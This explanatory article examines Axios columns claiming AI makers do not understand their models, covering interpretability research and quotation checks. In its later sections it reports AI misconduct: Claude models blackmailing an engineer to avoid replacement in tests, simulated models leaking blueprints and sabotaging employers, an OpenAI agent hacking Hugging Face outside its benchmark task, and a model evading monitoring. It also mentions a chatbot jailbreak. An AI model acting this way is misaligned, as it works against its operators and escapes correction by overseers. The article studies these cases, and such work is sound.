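# Jim VandeHei's Axios columns on AI makers not fully understanding their models

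## What did VandeHei and Allen argue?

On 9 June 2025 the American news company Axios published "The scariest AI reality", a *Behind the Curtain* column by two of its founders, Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen. The column was about large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. VandeHei and Allen argued that the companies building these models "don't know exactly why or how they work", and called this an indisputable truth. Their main evidence was the public admission by the companies' leaders that they do not fully understand what goes on inside their models. A week later VandeHei and Allen used that admission as a premise in a larger argument that AI could come to operate beyond human control.

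### The authors and their outlet

VandeHei is the chief executive of Axios. He spent more than a decade covering the presidency and Congress for the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post, according to his publisher, Hachette Book Group. He and Allen were among the founders of the politics site Politico before they started Axios in 2017. Allen writes the daily newsletters Axios AM and Axios PM, according to his Axios profile. The "Behind the Curtain" column reaches many of its readers through these newsletters, and Axios AM led with the second of the June columns.

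In *Axios coverage in Trump era* (2025), VandeHei explained that Axios has no opinion section because readers find it confusing to sort opinion from news when both come from one institution. He also promised to cover every topic, AI included, "clinically and unemotionally, like a doctor". "Behind the Curtain" fits that policy badly. In the June columns, VandeHei and Allen report facts and interviews, but they also draw large conclusions and tell readers how to feel about them ("Sit with that for a moment").

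When the columns appeared, Axios had a commercial agreement with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI (2025) announced it on 15 January, and Axios (2025) reported the terms the same day. Over three years, OpenAI would pay for new local newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. ChatGPT would answer users' questions with attributed summaries of Axios stories, and Axios would get access to OpenAI's technology. Neither June column mentions the agreement, although both discuss OpenAI and quote its chief executive, Sam Altman. Issie Lapowsky found in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026) that Axios leaves the deal out of most of its OpenAI coverage unless the story is about media deals. VandeHei told Lapowsky that the agreement is "silent" on editorial independence because both sides took it for granted, and that readers can decide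 for themselves whether the coverage is biased. The June columns hardly flatter OpenAI, and it is difficult to see a favour in them. But readers who don't know about the agreement have no reason to look for bias, and one passage of the 9 June column is ChatGPT's description of its own opacity, which "a human at OpenAI" had confirmed as accurate.

### Why an LLM is unlike Microsoft Word

VandeHei and Allen explain the problem by contrasting AI models with Microsoft Word, which "does precisely what it's engineered to do". Programmers wrote Word's rules, so when a user makes text bold, someone at Microsoft can find the lines of code responsible. The contrast is slightly overstated, since Word has bugs that nobody engineered, but a programmer can look for those bugs in the code.

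Engineers build an LLM by setting up a network of billions of adjustable numbers and a procedure for training it, rather than by writing its rules themselves. The procedure feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts the numbers very slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. By the end, the network predicts well, using numbers whose values no person chose.

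To answer a question, the finished model converts the text so far into numbers, passes them through the network and calculates a probability for each word (or piece of a word) that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each new word therefore depends on all of the network's billions of numbers, or in some designs on a large share of them. Whatever methods the model has learned for translating a sentence or doing a sum are somewhere in that arithmetic. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says these methods "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

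VandeHei and Allen call such a system a black box, meaning that anyone can see what goes in and what comes out, but no one can explain what happens in between. Anthropic's engineers can read every number in Claude and repeat every calculation, but they can't explain in terms a person could follow why those calculations led to one answer and not another. Interpretability research tries to provide that explanation by studying what happens inside the model.

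### The column of 9 June 2025

VandeHei and Allen write that no AI company disputes their opening claim, but that there is no sign that the companies, the government or the public are demanding a deeper understanding of the models. They attribute this to the race with China, which they say has led the people in charge to believe the risk is worth taking. Their example is a clause in President Trump's budget bill, then before the Senate, that would have barred states and localities from regulating AI for ten years.

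VandeHei and Allen then say they do not mean to be "alarmist" and want only to explain the black box "clinically", the word VandeHei had used in February. They repeat the denial later in the column, but it fits poorly with their other language, which describes machines going rogue and calls the gap in knowledge "the Great Unknown".

The middle of the column is a list of statements from the companies. It starts with ChatGPT, followed by Anthropic on a safety test in which Claude threatened to blackmail an engineer, and Altman on interpretability. Next are *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a written statement that Anthropic supplied for the column. The list ends with Elon Musk, whose company makes the model Grok, but his statement doesn't really belong there because it is about how dangerous AI is, not whether anyone understands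 it.

VandeHei and Allen offer a "reality check" only after this, citing a paper in which Apple's researchers reported that advanced models fail on sufficiently hard problems. That result concerns how capable the models are, not how well people understand them, since a weak model can be just as opaque as a strong one. At most, it casts doubt on the column's talk of "superhuman intelligence". VandeHei and Allen then move straight on, with a "but", to *AI 2027*, a scenario they call wholly speculative, in which competition with China pushes LLMs beyond human control. They finish with what they call the "safe-landing theory". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the heads of the other big companies expect that people will come to understand the models better and find ways to control them, and the companies have a strong commercial motive to make that happen.

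The column's first sentence claims that the companies do not know "exactly" why or how their models work, and its last makes the much stronger claim that the models make things up and threaten people, "and no one knows why". Five days earlier, Axios's morning newsletter had carried an item by Megan Morrone that was at odds with the stronger claim. Morrone described hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, as a basic feature of the technology and wrote that AI makers could do more to limit them but were putting speed and scale first. The column does not distinguish between having a decent general explanation of why LLMs make things up and being able to trace a particular falsehood through the network, though one can have the first without the second.

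The column also includes a single line near the top with the companies' best reply, which is that nobody needs to fully understand a technology to tame or trust it. VandeHei and Allen report this argument but do not answer it.

### "What if they're right?"

Their second column on the subject, published on 16 June, took its title from a remark of Amodei's. He had told them that everyone assumes AI's optimists and doomers are both exaggerating, and that no one asks what follows if they are not. In this *Behind the Curtain* column, VandeHei and Allen apply that question to the claim that LLMs could exceed human intelligence, escape control and threaten human existence. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

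1. The companies do not know why their models respond the way they do.
2. For LLMs to be worth trillions of dollars, they must work through hard problems on their own, as "agents", with little human oversight.
3. The big companies believe they are close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the authors describe loosely as independent thought and action at an advanced human level.
4. A model like that might do whatever it calculated to be in its own interest. Unless people understand LLMs far better than they do now, the answer to what would stop it is "Not much".
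5. People would need a way to detect such a capability before release, and a foolproof kill switch. At present the public has to trust companies that are under pressure to be first, and a government that fears China may not want to slow them down.

The admission that AI makers don't fully understand their models enters the argument at the first step and matters at the fourth, where it removes a safeguard. It gives no reason to expect that a model would have interests of its own or act on them, so VandeHei and Allen support that claim with test results, in which engineers have repeatedly caught models trying to deceive people about their intentions, and with testimony from insiders. By Axios' count, at least ten people had left the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. Several leaders who stayed, including Musk and Amodei, put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more.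 On the politics, VandeHei and Allen quote Vice President JD Vance. Asked whether the government could step in to stop a dangerous AI, he said "I don't know", because China might not stop too.

### The columns around them

The two pieces came in the middle of a run of AI columns. According to Axios's summary, Amodei told VandeHei and Allen in late May that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10-20% within one to five years. The reaction was large, and some people accused Amodei of doomerism, which may be why the June columns are so defensive. *Your AI survival kit* (2025), published on 4 June, gave practical advice on which chatbots to try and how to write instructions for them. It mentions that VandeHei has a "JimGPT" trained on hundreds of speeches and columns. The warning five days later that nobody knows how these systems work therefore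 came from people who use them heavily and urge everyone else to do the same.

*An AI Marshall Plan* (25 June 2025) proposes a special committee of Congress, modelled on one that oversaw nuclear weapons from the 1940s to the 1970s. Its members would examine LLMs in secret before release, "to fully understand their capabilities". This would be hard if, as VandeHei and Allen had written on 9 June, the creators themselves do not know how smart or independent the models could become.

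After that, the columns did not mention the admission for a while. In September, *Why you should be AI-obsessed* (2025) gave reasons for writing so much about AI, but ignorance about the models was not among them. It also conceded that every AI company and investor has a "massive incentive" to hype AI. Later that month, *Tectonic shifts & the Epicenter* (2025) repeated the danger without the admission, citing a 25% estimate from Amodei and telling readers to "sit with that sentence". In the last months of the year, *Ever-growing AI inequality gap* (2025) and *Trump bets party, presidency on AI* (2025) focused on money and votes.

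### The 2023 original

The idea was not new in June. VandeHei and Allen credit Scott Rosenberg, Axios' managing editor for technology, who had made the case in Axios' *AI's scariest mystery* in July 2023. Rosenberg wrote that AI's builders often cannot predict or explain how their systems behave, and that this was common knowledge among them but new to almost everyone else. He added that saying AI is all mathematics in the end is like saying the human body is all atoms.

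Part of Rosenberg's explanation was randomness: the same question can get different answers, and developers can adjust a setting called temperature to make the output more or less varied. Rosenberg quotes the mathematician Stephen Wolfram, who observed that a model that always picks the top-ranked word tends to write flat, repetitive essays, and that nobody has a scientific account of why. But randomness is a different problem from opacity. A model at its lowest temperature gives much the same answer every time, yet the reasons for that answer are no easier to trace. The 2025 column is clearer because it leaves randomness out.

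The danger Rosenberg described, people misusing a chatbot, was also smaller, and anyone can test for it. Four researchers had just published a way to defeat the major chatbots' safety rules by adding some extra code to a request. Rosenberg reasoned that if developers cannot predict the response to a new prompt, they cannot build guardrails that will hold.

The 2023 article also included sceptics. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had called the "blackboxness" of neural networks "vastly exaggerated". He argued that researchers have excellent tools for taking the networks apart, and that the obstacles are cultural and political, because building things seems cooler than understanding them and the funding goes to companies. Other critics argued that saying "we don't know how it works" helps AI companies avoid accountability.

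VandeHei and Allen cite Rosenberg's article but not these objections. Narayanan was not speaking for an AI company, so his objection is consistent with their sentence that no AI company disputes the claim, but it contradicts their word "indisputable". The accountability objection matters more for their kind of journalism, because if the admission serves the companies' interests, a column that relies on the companies' word needs other support.

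### The restatement of September 2026

In April 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) listed six facts under the headline "We've been warned". One was that AI companies were growing less transparent with outsiders as their models grew more powerful. On 4 September, the day after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the column returned to its older complaint that the companies themselves don't fully understand their models. Under the headline "AI creators race to understand their creations", it now tied this ignorance to danger, stating that the people building AI admit they "can't fully control their AI because they don't fully understand it".

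To support this claim, Axios no longer cites *AI 2027*, China or the odds of catastrophe, and instead points to what the companies do. Every frontier lab, meaning every company at the leading edge, now has a team that tries to work out what its own AI is doing. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had released a large open set of interpretability tools the previous December and called them "a microscope". A standing research team is better evidence than a chief executive's remark, because people do not usually pay to investigate what they already know. The column gives no support for its opening claim that no industry in history has ever done such a thing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said that developers cannot design a model's specific behaviours as they would with ordinary software, and are instead "sort of growing it", which is a better image than the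 earlier comparison with Microsoft Word.

Axios also reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, instead of solving the problems in a coding benchmark they had been assigned. This is misalignment, in which a model uses methods its makers did not intend, and it happened outside any safety test. OpenAI slowed its most advanced training while it strengthened security.

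The hack is an awkward illustration of the column's thesis, though. OpenAI had lost control of the agent, but investigators could read its reasoning afterwards, and it was perfectly clear. The agent had noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope", that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same, and it carried on. The case for the thesis has to be that stated reasons are not always the real ones, and DeepMind's researchers are looking for such "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state". There was also so much evidence that outside investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

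Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), published the same day, added that Astra is better than its predecessors at avoiding monitoring. That Tuesday, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, had written that checking whether models stick to their intended goals "is starting to get really hard". He wrote that researchers would need new techniques, perhaps from interpretability, to keep up.

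## Did the companies say what the columns report?

In their 9 June column, VandeHei and Allen promised to show "in their own words" that the heads of the largest AI companies all agree that their models are a black box. Most of the words they quote are genuine, but the column leaves out qualifications and replies in the originals. Two other quotations, which VandeHei and Allen got from ChatGPT, are much weaker evidence.

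### Amodei's essay

The column quotes *The Urgency of Interpretability* accurately. Amodei wrote that outsiders are right to be concerned that AI's makers do not understand their own creations, and that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He also thinks this ignorance is dangerous. He expects systems far more powerful than today's within a few years, and considers it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

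But two sentences after the passage that appears in the column, Amodei writes that "multiple recent breakthroughs" have convinced him that researchers have a real chance of seeing inside the models. Much of the essay is about that chance, though the essay is also partly a sales pitch. Amodei asks scientists to join the field, urges OpenAI and Google DeepMind to spend more on it, and warns competitors that Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage.

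He is more exact than the column about what nobody knows. He writes that when a model summarises a financial document, its makers have no idea "at a specific or precise level" why it chooses one word over another. In a footnote he compares this with economies and snowflakes, which people understand in principle but not in detail. The comparison somewhat weakens the word "unprecedented", although a snowflake is not a technology.

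More seriously, the June columns report Amodei's fear of catastrophe but leave out what he says about the lack of evidence for it. He writes that models do behave in unexpected ways, "though none that have yet risen to major levels of concern". He describes the case that training might produce deceitful or power-seeking models as "vague theoretical arguments", which some people find compelling and others laughable, and says he sympathises with both reactions. In another footnote he adds that truly compelling evidence of the dangers of autonomous AI does not yet exist, and that interpretability is the most likely way to find it. On his account, opacity makes it hard to show either that a model is dangerous or that it is safe. This is consistent with the 10-25% chance of catastrophe that Axios attributed to him a week later, since a person can fear something without being able to prove it.

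The columns also don't report what Amodei wanted done. He asked governments for "light-touch rules" under which companies would disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. For the time being, he opposed requiring companies to inspect the insides of their models, because the methods were so immature that it was unclear what a law should require. He also wanted controls on chip exports to China, arguing that if democracies had a lead of one or two years, they could "spend" some of it on understanding their models before building much stronger ones. VandeHei and Allen present the race with China as the reason nobody insists on understanding the models, whereas Amodei proposed a way to gain time for that work. The controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

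Amodei has since asked for much more. In June 2026, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued that disclosure was no longer enough. He now wants qualified outsiders to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated AI research that could speed up the other three

The government could then block a model that failed. He proposes this because the risks have become visible, above all in the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The proposal depends on measuring what models can do, and its main provisions do not require a company to explain how a model works inside.

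### Altman in Geneva

Altman's sentence, "We certainly have not solved interpretability," comes from an interview with Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, at the AI for Good summit in Geneva on 30 May 2024. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), Thompson reminded Altman of saying the year before that he would worry much less about AI if people could understand what was happening inside it, even in a single neuron. Thompson asked whether OpenAI had solved that. Altman said it had not, and that nothing was close to the point where "everybody can go home".

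Thompson then asked whether not understanding what is happening is an argument against releasing more powerful models, the question VandeHei and Allen built a column on a year later. Altman replied that nobody understands Thompson's brain neuron by neuron either, yet people can see that he follows rules and can ask him to explain what he thinks. Altman also said that there are other ways to understand a system, and that the behaviour of these systems is "extremely well characterized".

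The column omits this exchange, which it could have reported in one sentence, so its readers see the admission without the defence that followed almost immediately. Whether or not the comparison with a brain is sound, it was the OpenAI chief's direct answer to the column's main worry.

The Digital Watch transcript is machine-generated, carries a warning about its accuracy, and at one point renders ChatGPT as "Chat2BT". But Inquirer's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn't understand how AI works* (2024) includes the same admission, follow-up question and comparison with the brain, so there is little doubt that the exchange took place. The phrase "extremely well characterized" is less certain because the Inquirer article does not include it.

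VandeHei and Allen also read Altman's sentence too broadly when they write that he and others "can't interpret the why" of what LLMs do. In Geneva, Altman said that interpretability could work at "many levels", and he conceded ignorance only at the level of the neurons. He had made the same distinction on 1 May, when he told Harvard Magazine (2024) that people could understand these systems "in important ways". He was unsure whether anyone could work out what every artificial neuron was doing, or whether that was even the right question.

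### The quotations supplied by ChatGPT

ChatGPT's account of its own opacity, which an OpenAI employee confirmed for the column, contains two quotations attributed to OpenAI.

In the first, OpenAI's researchers "bluntly" admit that they "have not yet developed human-understandable explanations" for why a model produces particular outputs. Exact-phrase web searches find the sentence only in the Axios column. That doesn't prove ChatGPT invented it, since someone at OpenAI may have said it aloud or written it somewhere search engines miss. But chatbots are known to invent quotations, and the OpenAI employee may have been vouching only for the gist. Without a source, the sentence isn't safe to cite as OpenAI's words.

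The columns also didn't need ChatGPT's sentence, because OpenAI had published admissions at least as blunt. In a 2023 post about using GPT-4 to explain the neurons of an older model, OpenAI researchers wrote of language models that "our understanding of how they work internally is still very limited". OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4*, published on 6 June 2024, one week after Altman's assurances in Geneva, stated that "we don't really understand the inner workings of neural networks". It explained that engineers can design, assess and fix a car from the specifications of its parts, but nobody designs a neural network directly, and it can't be broken down into identifiable parts. It concluded that nobody can yet judge an AI system's safety the way engineers judge a car's. This post would have supported VandeHei and Allen's argument much better than ChatGPT's sentence, because it makes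 the connection their columns need between the lack of understanding and safety.

The second quotation is real but concerns different models. According to ChatGPT, OpenAI had changed the architecture of GPT-4 and admitted that "more research is needed" to understand why some versions hallucinated more than earlier ones. Those words match a passage in the system card that OpenAI (2025) published on 16 April for two newer models, o3 and o4-mini. A system card reports a model's tests and known risks. OpenAI was comparing o3 and o4-mini with their predecessor, o1. All three are reasoning models, which OpenAI trains to work through a problem at length before answering. The passage does not mention GPT-4 or a change of architecture.

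The comparison used two sets of questions. PersonQA covers publicly known facts about people, and SimpleQA has about four thousand factual questions with short answers.

| Result | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA, hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA, correct | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA, hallucinated | 44% | 51% | 79% |

On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1, and o4-mini three times as often. ChatGPT called the increase "surprising", but OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse, because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. The o3 result was more puzzling, since the model got more answers right than o1 but also more wrong. OpenAI partly explained this by saying that o3 "tends to make more claims overall".

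The figures support this if both percentages are shares of all the questions, as they appear to be. If so, out of every 100 PersonQA questions, o1 gave neither a correct nor a hallucinated answer to 37, and o3 to only 8. o3 therefore answered 29 more questions, and in total gave 12 more correct answers and 17 more false ones. This describes fairly well how hallucinations increased, but it doesn't explain why training made o3 so much more likely to answer, and OpenAI did not claim to know.

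So the column's general point still holds, though the true story would have supported it better, since it was less than two months old and included numbers. The error matters more because it shows gaps in the checking. VandeHei and Allen relied on a chatbot for evidence about chatbots, and the confirmation from OpenAI did not catch a mistake about the company's own models.

### Anthropic's statement and its 2024 paper

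Anthropic wrote its statement for the column, so there is no earlier original to compare it with. In the statement, Anthropic calls understanding AI "an urgent issue to solve" and credits its research team with "significant strides". VandeHei and Allen print both parts, then direct readers to a paper, "Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model", but don't describe its contents.

In that text, a summary of a longer technical paper, Anthropic makes the column's point, writing that "We mostly treat AI models as a black box". It then reports a partial exception: researchers had identified how Claude Sonnet, a model already in public use, represents millions of concepts. They could also change Claude's answers by strengthening or suppressing a concept. Anthropic acknowledges that the researchers had found a small subset of the model's concepts, that a complete search with the same method would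 take far more computing power than training the model had, and that knowing which concepts a model has does not reveal how it uses them.

A year before the column, Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) had described the work in plain language, including the expense and the unknown number of concepts still to find. When Thompson asked Altman in Geneva to name a breakthrough in interpretability, he cited a demonstration by Anthropic, his competitor, that came from this research. The column only links to the research, so it leaves out the best evidence that the models are not complete black boxes.

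### Does no company dispute it?

VandeHei and Allen write that AI companies don't fully understand their models and that "none of the AI companies dispute this." The record supports them on Anthropic and OpenAI, but the column offers very little evidence about the other companies. Musk's statement is about danger, Google's chief executive appears only as an optimist, and Meta does not appear.

VandeHei and Allen could have quoted Pichai of Google, who told Scott Pelley of CBS in 2023 that people in the field call one aspect of these systems a "black box". He added, according to Quartz, "You don't fully understand. And you can't quite tell why it said this." Pelley asked why Google had released such a system to the public anyway, and Pichai answered that people don't fully understand the human mind either. The linguist Emily Bender called this answer a "rhetorical sleight of hand", according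 to AIwire (2023). Altman gave the same answer in Geneva a year later.

The same interview shows why a company's claim not to understand its model needs checking. Pichai's remark followed a story about a Google model that could translate Bengali, supposedly without any training in the language. AIwire also reported an objection that the model had most likely seen Bengali in training. A researcher named Mitchell suspected that Google did not understand how its system worked and had an incentive not to. If the objection is right, the model's ability seemed mysterious partly because Google had not looked closely enough at its own training data.

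VandeHei and Allen made the claim in its most defensible form on 16 June. They acknowledged that the makers know what data goes into a model and the general patterns it uses to answer questions, but said the makers concede they don't know "with precision" how it works. This is close to Amodei's own wording, and nothing Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has published contradicts it.

The companies disagree with one another about what follows from the admission. In 2024, Altman thought well-tested behaviour was reason enough to keep releasing models. His tone has since darkened, and in September 2026 he told Axios (2026) that the next generation would be "sobering for everybody", though he was talking about the models' power and risks, not how well anyone understands them. OpenAI's own researchers, as their comparison with cars shows, thought the lack of understanding was a real obstacle to judging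 safety.

Amodei goes further and wants much more understanding, though not complete understanding, before the most powerful systems arrive. VandeHei and Allen give a one-line reply on behalf of all the companies, that full understanding is unnecessary. That is a fair summary of Altman's and Pichai's views but not of Anthropic's, since the company told them in the same column that it is "crucial we understand how AI works" before AI transforms the economy and everyday life.

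## How much do the makers understand about their models?

A company can know four different things about a model: how it designed and trained the model, how the model behaves in tests, what in the training caused a particular behaviour, and which steps inside the network led to a particular answer. When VandeHei and Allen write that the companies don't know "exactly why or how" their models work, they don't distinguish between these kinds of knowledge.

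The makers know the design and training of their models best, because they chose them. Amodei says the main choices are the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. The makers also know a lot about behaviour, since they can measure it, as OpenAI did with hallucinations. But a test covers only the situations that somebody thought of. Amodei writes that there are a huge number of ways to trick a model into breaking its safety rules, and that developers can discover them only in practice. Deceit is even harder to test for, and he compares trying to detect it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

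When AI makers say they don't fully understand their models, they mostly mean that they don't fully know what in training caused an answer or what steps inside the network produced it. Researchers can know one without the other. For instance, they might trace an answer through the network without knowing which training texts the model learned it from.

### Features and circuits

An LLM consists of layers of artificial neurons, simple units that each combine numbers from the previous layer and pass on a new number. The obvious way to study such a network is to look for what makes each neuron respond. This partly worked in models that process images. Researchers found a neuron that responded to cars and saw that it relied on other neurons that responded to wheels in the lower part of the picture.

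In language models, most neurons responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. Amodei attributes this to superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. A concept is a combination of neurons, much as a chord is a combination of piano keys, so researchers learn little from looking at a single neuron.

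To separate the overlapping patterns in a model's activity, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on that activity. It represents the activity as a sum of fixed patterns, each multiplied by a strength, and uses this representation to reconstruct the original. It has a very large number of patterns available but can use only a few for any piece of text. Under that restriction, many of the patterns come to match concepts that people can recognise, and these patterns are called features.

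Some of the features, or concepts, that Anthropic has found in its models are surprisingly subtle. Amodei mentions one for literal or figurative hedging or hesitating, and one for "genres of music that express discontent". Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and used another AI system to help label them. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so the 30 million would be at most 3% of the total. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

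Anthropic then looked for circuits, which are groups of connected features that each carry out a step of the processing. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?"

1. The words of the question activate features for Dallas and for capital cities.
2. A circuit for "located within" connects the Dallas feature to a Texas feature, although the question never mentions Texas.
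3. The Texas and capital features together activate a feature for Austin.
4. The model answers "Austin".

Anthropic's researchers checked this by replacing the Texas features with those for California, and the model then answered "Sacramento". So they could describe the model's internal steps reasonably well for this question. But by April 2025 they had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

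Researchers can also see explanations that aren't there. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found that the standard analysis of the time detected a response to the people's emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has the same problem. Its methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing because their numbers are random. So a convincing label on a feature is weak evidence by itself. The California experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the answer in a predictable way, though Méloux and colleagues found that even causal methods can mislead.

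### Is the ignorance exaggerated?

The results from 2023 don't support Arvind Narayanan's claim that year, quoted by Axios, that researchers had excellent tools for taking neural networks apart. Cammarata recalls two of these results in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. When Anthropic's researchers scored the neurons of a tiny language model on how well a person could interpret them, the median neuron got 0 out of 14. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

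Narayanan's other point, that the obstacles were cultural and political, looks better now. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata helped find the original example of superposition, in an image model, and now thinks it was misread. Many neurons that seem to detect unrelated things began by detecting one thing and then expanded to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

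Using better tools, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, have one main job (strictly, 90% of neuron "poles"). Only 2-4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. If the hypothesis holds up, LLMs are much less opaque than Amodei's account suggests. Researchers would still have a lot of work to do, because a person can know what every part of a machine does without knowing how the parts combined to produce a particular result.

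Eight days after the column, the writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio replied to Axios's coverage in *The Black Box Myth*. "We know how LLMs work," Salvaggio (2025) wrote, explaining that "they associate words in a vast vector space". A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and words with related uses get similar lists. Salvaggio accepts that nobody knows how the model processes all those numbers, or how it arrived at particular correlations from its training data. He also says that Amodei's admission is accurate in its context. He and Amodei therefore agree on most of the facts, and the dispute is about whether knowing the general principle amounts to knowing how a model works.

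The Dallas circuit is a good test of that. Word association could produce the right answer easily, since Dallas and Austin must appear together in many texts. But a model that only paired the question's words with a likely next word would have no Texas step in the middle, so nobody could replace that step and get the capital of California. Amodei also reports that Claude plans ahead for rhymes when it writes poetry, which is hard to describe as pairing neighbouring words.

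Salvaggio could answer that the links from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin are themselves statistical associations learned from text. They are, but "association" in this sense covers any procedure a network could learn, from copying a phrase to working through a problem in stages. Salvaggio is right that LLMs are not a complete mystery. However, interpretability researchers are asking which procedure the model used, and his general principle is too broad to identify it.

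### The blackmail test

The column's closing complaint that "no one knows why" models threaten people is based on a test of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic described the test in the model's system card, in a passage that the developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. Anthropic had Claude act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also told Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

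Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said the new system shared its values and was more capable. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values.

Salvaggio thinks the prompt dictated this result. The testers gave the model a threat of shutdown and a compromising secret, and left it only two options, blackmail or accepting the shutdown. The model then wrote text to suit the scene, "just as it would if asked to write a story". He contrasts this with another of Anthropic's experiments, in which the same model, Claude, handled data from the trial of an imaginary drug. The researchers had told it to "act boldly in service of your values", and it wrote emails reporting fraud to the government and the press.

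The contrast shows that prompts matter a lot. But the prompt didn't fully determine the outcome, since 16% of runs didn't end in blackmail. Salvaggio also doesn't explain why this model's runs so often ended in blackmail in this scenario.

Later in June 2025, Anthropic published a larger study. According to VentureBeat, its researchers placed 16 leading models in simulated companies, where they could read email and act on their own. Models from every major provider sabotaged their employers in some scenarios that threatened the models' goals or existence. Some resorted to blackmail, some leaked defence blueprints, and in extreme scenarios some took actions that could have led to a person's death. These results made a mistake specific to Anthropic's training a less likely cause. They suggested a cause the companies have in common, such as the text that many of their models learn from.

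Nearly a year later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, gave Anthropic's explanation. After pretraining, the stage in which an LLM learns to predict text, the company trains it further to be a helpful and safe assistant. The researchers had three suspicions:

- The safety training had accidentally encouraged the behaviour.
- The behaviour had spread from training in other skills.
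- The safety training had left a gap, and the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

The researchers now think a gap in Claude 4's safety training was largely responsible for its behavior in the test. The training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools to act with. When given control of an inbox in the test, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. The researchers write that it had "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction. The Next Web (2026) quotes a blunter statement from Anthropic, which blames "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

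This is close to what Salvaggio had written the year before, but unlike Salvaggio, Anthropic could run experiments. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the safety training had shaped the Claude character rather than the whole model.

The researchers then tried to train the behaviour away. Training on examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in very similar scenarios lowered the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as the best of these datasets, with one twenty-eighth as much text. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and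 stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs in the version of the test used for the larger study. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero, but a zero can overstate how well a model behaves. Training on similar scenarios brought Claude Sonnet 4.5 close to zero, yet it still misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar ones. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the larger study, but newer models may have been trained on text about it.

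Anthropic explains the blackmail by its causes in training, much as an epidemiologist explains lung cancer by identifying a cause across many patients without following the disease through any one patient's cells. The evidence is good but incomplete. Adding stories about good AIs reduced the blackmail, but that doesn't prove that stories about bad ones caused it. A more direct test would be to remove depictions of evil AIs from the pretraining text and see whether the blackmail disappeared. The researchers rule out the other two suspicions mainly because misbehaviour fell slightly during further training. But that training was aimed at making the model harmless, so the drop is weak evidence about whether training in other skills could have been to blame.

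Kutasov and colleagues admit that they don't fully understand why their methods work. For example, they can't explain why Claude learns its principles better from documents than from the same material presented as a chat, and they write that such gaps limit their ability to predict what the methods will do in new settings. Their explanation also doesn't trace a single threat through the network, as the Dallas circuit does for a single answer.

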